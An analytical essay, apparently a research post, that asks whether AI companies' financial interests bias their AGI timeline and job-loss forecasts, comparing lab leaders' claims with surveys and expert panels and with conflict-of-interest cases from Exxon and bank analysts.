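| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | Passes an older set of tests, including a maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
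| Huang | March 2024 | Does well on every human test | By March 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | Passes the tests above, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Beats top professionals at nearly all desk work | 2047, if this century |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | Beats top professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if this century |

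### How much interest could explain

Hassabis's range centres on 2029, about four years before the harder Metaculus date and 21 years before the expert panel's. The forecasters differ in much besides their financial interests, so those interests may not explain all of either gap. The panel's definition is stricter than "human-level AI", and wording alone moved the AI Impacts answers by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project sells no AI and gets dates close to the labs', so forecasters can reach a lab's conclusion without a lab's financial interest.

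Huang's 2024 forecast is close to the date Metaculus gives for the easier set of tests, so there is little left for Nvidia's interest to explain. His claim that AGI has already arrived puts it earlier than the central forecast of any group in the table, but he means something much weaker by "AGI".

On jobs, Huang is closer to the outside experts than Amodei is. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI-company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected only a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the experts expected that share to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Amodei has suggested that unemployment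 could reach 10% to 20% within five years.

Huang's dismissal of danger has much less support. Between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But they weren't asked about 2030, so someone who expects AGI in 2047 could give that answer and still put the chance of extinction by 2030 close to Huang's zero.

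None of these groups forecasts AI reliably. Murphy's team acknowledge that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025. Their own panel expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The spring panel also expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed on 11 May.

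So part of the gap between the labs and the panel may come from the panel's error. But its members may expect the last few abilities to take much longer than the first, and they could still be right about 2050.

### Inside and outside the companies

A company's interest should affect its staff as well as its chief executive, so people who work in the industry should forecast faster progress than academics. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every suitable question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

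This is some evidence that having a stake in AGI doesn't have a large effect on forecasts, but the panel isn't well suited to detecting such an effect. Only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Those 20 were split among companies that sell quite different things, and most of the other 56 may gain nothing from a forecast of AGI.

Karger and colleagues recruited their industry group from the organisations that build frontier models, and also found more disagreement within groups than between them. The median respondent in each group expected economic growth of about 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual official forecast. Lab staff who privately shared their leaders' most dramatic predictions and expected AI to spread quickly would have forecast much faster growth. The staff surveyed may doubt those predictions, or they may agree with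 Narayanan and Kapoor that companies adopt new technology slowly.

Interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 give a different impression (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Most of the seven who worked at frontier labs saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research. The nine academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Four former lab researchers had mixed views.

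Field's team may have found a divide that the surveys didn't because it asked a different question. People can disagree about whether AI will automate AI research and still give similar forecasts for self-driving taxis or economic growth. Field's sample was also small and far from random. The researchers invited 182 people and ended up with 25 participants, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers into categories.

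The former lab staff are the most interesting group because they have inside knowledge but no longer draw a lab salary. If money alone had shaped their views, they should sound more like academics after they leave, but four people are too few to show whether they do.

### People whose incentives changed

Kokotajlo is a useful case because we know what he thought before he joined a lab. In 2018 his forecasts implied AGI in about 2070. He had moved to 2050 by early 2020 and to 2030 by November of that year, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3. He joined OpenAI in 2022, so his salary there can't explain a forecast he already held. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. His timeline stayed short throughout. Today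 he leads an organisation best known for predicting AGI soon, so he has a reputation to defend.

Geoffrey Hinton shortened his forecast not long before he left Google. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, the month he announced that he was leaving so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, he put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

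Yann LeCun's incentives changed in the opposite direction. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, even though Meta was spending billions on them. He then left to found a company that is developing an alternative. This opinion now helps him raise money, but he already held it at Meta, where it was awkward, so his new company can't be the reason for it.

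People with a commercial stake in AI don't always have short timelines. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work and would seem to benefit if investors expected that to happen soon. FutureSearch (2026), which tracks named forecasters, lists him as an exception to the general trend toward shorter timelines between 2023 and 2025.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) explains that a survey's average can move simply because different people answered. FutureSearch avoided this problem by tracking individuals, and found that nearly all of them moved in the same direction at the same time. During 2025, most of those who changed their forecasts pushed their dates for AGI later, including Amodei, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

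Amodei's change of mind is evidence against the theory that funding drives his forecasts. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and secured promises of up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia that November, so a purely strategic forecaster would have had every reason to stick with an early date. Amodei moved to a later one at about the same time as people with no lab to finance. FutureSearch had to infer some dates from loosely worded remarks and grouped the forecasts into four periods, so it can't show what Amodei was saying in the week of any particular deal.

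### Why no group is neutral

Academics have less money at stake than lab staff, but their careers are at stake too. One of Field's interviewees said an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another thought a department could lose its funding over such talk, and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Lab researchers told Field's team that committed believers tend to leave universities for the labs. This pressure and these departures would make universities look more sceptical than the evidence justifies, while investors and recruitment would make the labs look less sceptical than it justifies.

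Funding connects groups that seem independent. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the expert panel and for Karger's survey. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. His investment doesn't seem to have moved the results towards Anthropic's view, since the panel's dates are more than twenty years later than the company's.

The forecasters also read the same things. The AI Futures Project has used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and members of the expert panel and several of Field's interviewees cited them too. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, all of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. When Murphy's team asked the panel whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, the optimists' most common reason was that Hassabis, DeepMind's chief,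 had said the lab was close to solving one. Their agreement with him is therefore not independent support for what he said.

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" progress scenario, the one closest to the lab leaders' claims. The average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030, an error that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. Someone certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" should answer 23, and so should someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would and a 77% chance that none would. The first person might be sure that progress won't be rapid, so the figure can't show how many experts take the labs' timelines seriously.

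### Exxon's climate projections

In other industries, researchers have compared interested forecasts with what happened. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes did this for an oil company in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023). They collected every available global temperature projection that Exxon's scientists had recorded or published between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed. They compared them first by date, then after adjusting for the difference between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels.

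Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. On average the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened, and their projections were at least as accurate as those of academic and government researchers. But in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or on speculation.

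Exxon's interest distorted what the company said about its scientists' calculations, but evidently not the calculations themselves. The company had good forecasts and told people that good forecasts were impossible. This doesn't quite prove that Raymond lied, because he may have disbelieved his own scientists or avoided reading their work closely. Exxon's researchers also published some of the work in journals, so not all of it was secret.

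### Analysts who recommended their banks' clients

The finance researchers Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied a different kind of bias in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank manages the sale, and analysts at the same bank often advise investors to buy the stock. For companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, Michaely and Womack compared "buy" recommendations from the bank that had managed the sale with those from other banks.

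In the year after the recommendation, the stocks that independent analysts had picked did better than those picked by the companies' own banks, by more than 18 percentage points. The banks' analysts did better when they recommended companies that weren't their clients, so lower skill alone doesn't explain the gap. Investors seemed to suspect a bias but underestimated it. Share prices rose by 4.4% on an independent recommendation and by 2.7% on one from the company's own bank, a much smaller gap than the one over the following year.

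The study measures the bias but can't show whether the analysts believed what they wrote. They may have wanted to please a client, or they may have come to admire its managers after spending months with them, much as the students in the mock lawsuit came to believe in their own side. Or the company may have picked the bank whose analyst already thought most highly of it.

Private records later showed what some analysts believed. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch called a stock "a piece of junk" while his bank was recommending it. Like Exxon's scientists, he privately disagreed with what his company said in public. Nobody has shown that most of the analysts in Michaely and Womack's sample did too.

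### Which case the AI companies resemble

The labs' record so far looks more like that of analysts who believed their recommendations than like Exxon's. OpenAI's founders told each other in private that AGI might be close, and Sutskever's private forecasts, like the labs' public ones, were too early. The closest example of a contradiction between private and public statements is Anthropic's August risk report. The private version expressed less confidence than the public one that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of the company's research. As with Exxon, the private version was more alarming, but the difference was small. Most of the private evidence, however, comes from OpenAI's early years.

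Huang's public position has more in common with Raymond's. He sells the product, tells officials that forecasts of catastrophe are unscientific, and warns against rules based on them. But someone who was right about his product would say the same. The Exxon case was damning because of the company's own projections, and nobody outside Nvidia has seen a comparable document. Nvidia may not have one. Exxon employed climate scientists who ran models, while a chip company needs to forecast orders for the next few years and doesn't need a view on AGI. So there is no good reason yet to class Nvidia with Exxon.

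### Were these cases chosen because they were bad?

The Exxon case is famous because investigators found that the company's private and public forecasts contradicted each other. If the two had agreed, few people would have written about them, so we can't use the case to estimate how often companies contradict their own projections. It shows only that a large company can do so for decades.

Michaely and Womack's study is less open to this objection, because they compared recommendations across two years of share sales instead of picking notorious ones. For a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues gathered all the evidence they could find on sponsorship in medical research. They combined dozens of studies and found that research sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other research. This too is an average, and many of the sponsored studies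 were presumably sound.

Forecasters with a stake in the outcome are sometimes right. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. The forecast was good publicity for his industry, and it proved close to correct. He then lowered the predicted pace to a doubling every two years, although the faster pace would have promoted the industry better.

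A stake in the outcome seems to bias forecasts most when nobody can check them soon. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) compared analysts whose banks had managed a company's share sale with analysts at other banks. The analysts at the managing banks gave more favourable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth, but their forecasts of the next earnings, which would be public within months, were not generally higher. If the same pattern holds for AI companies, Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter and Anthropic's estimate of its current research speed should be less biased than anything either company says about the 2030s.
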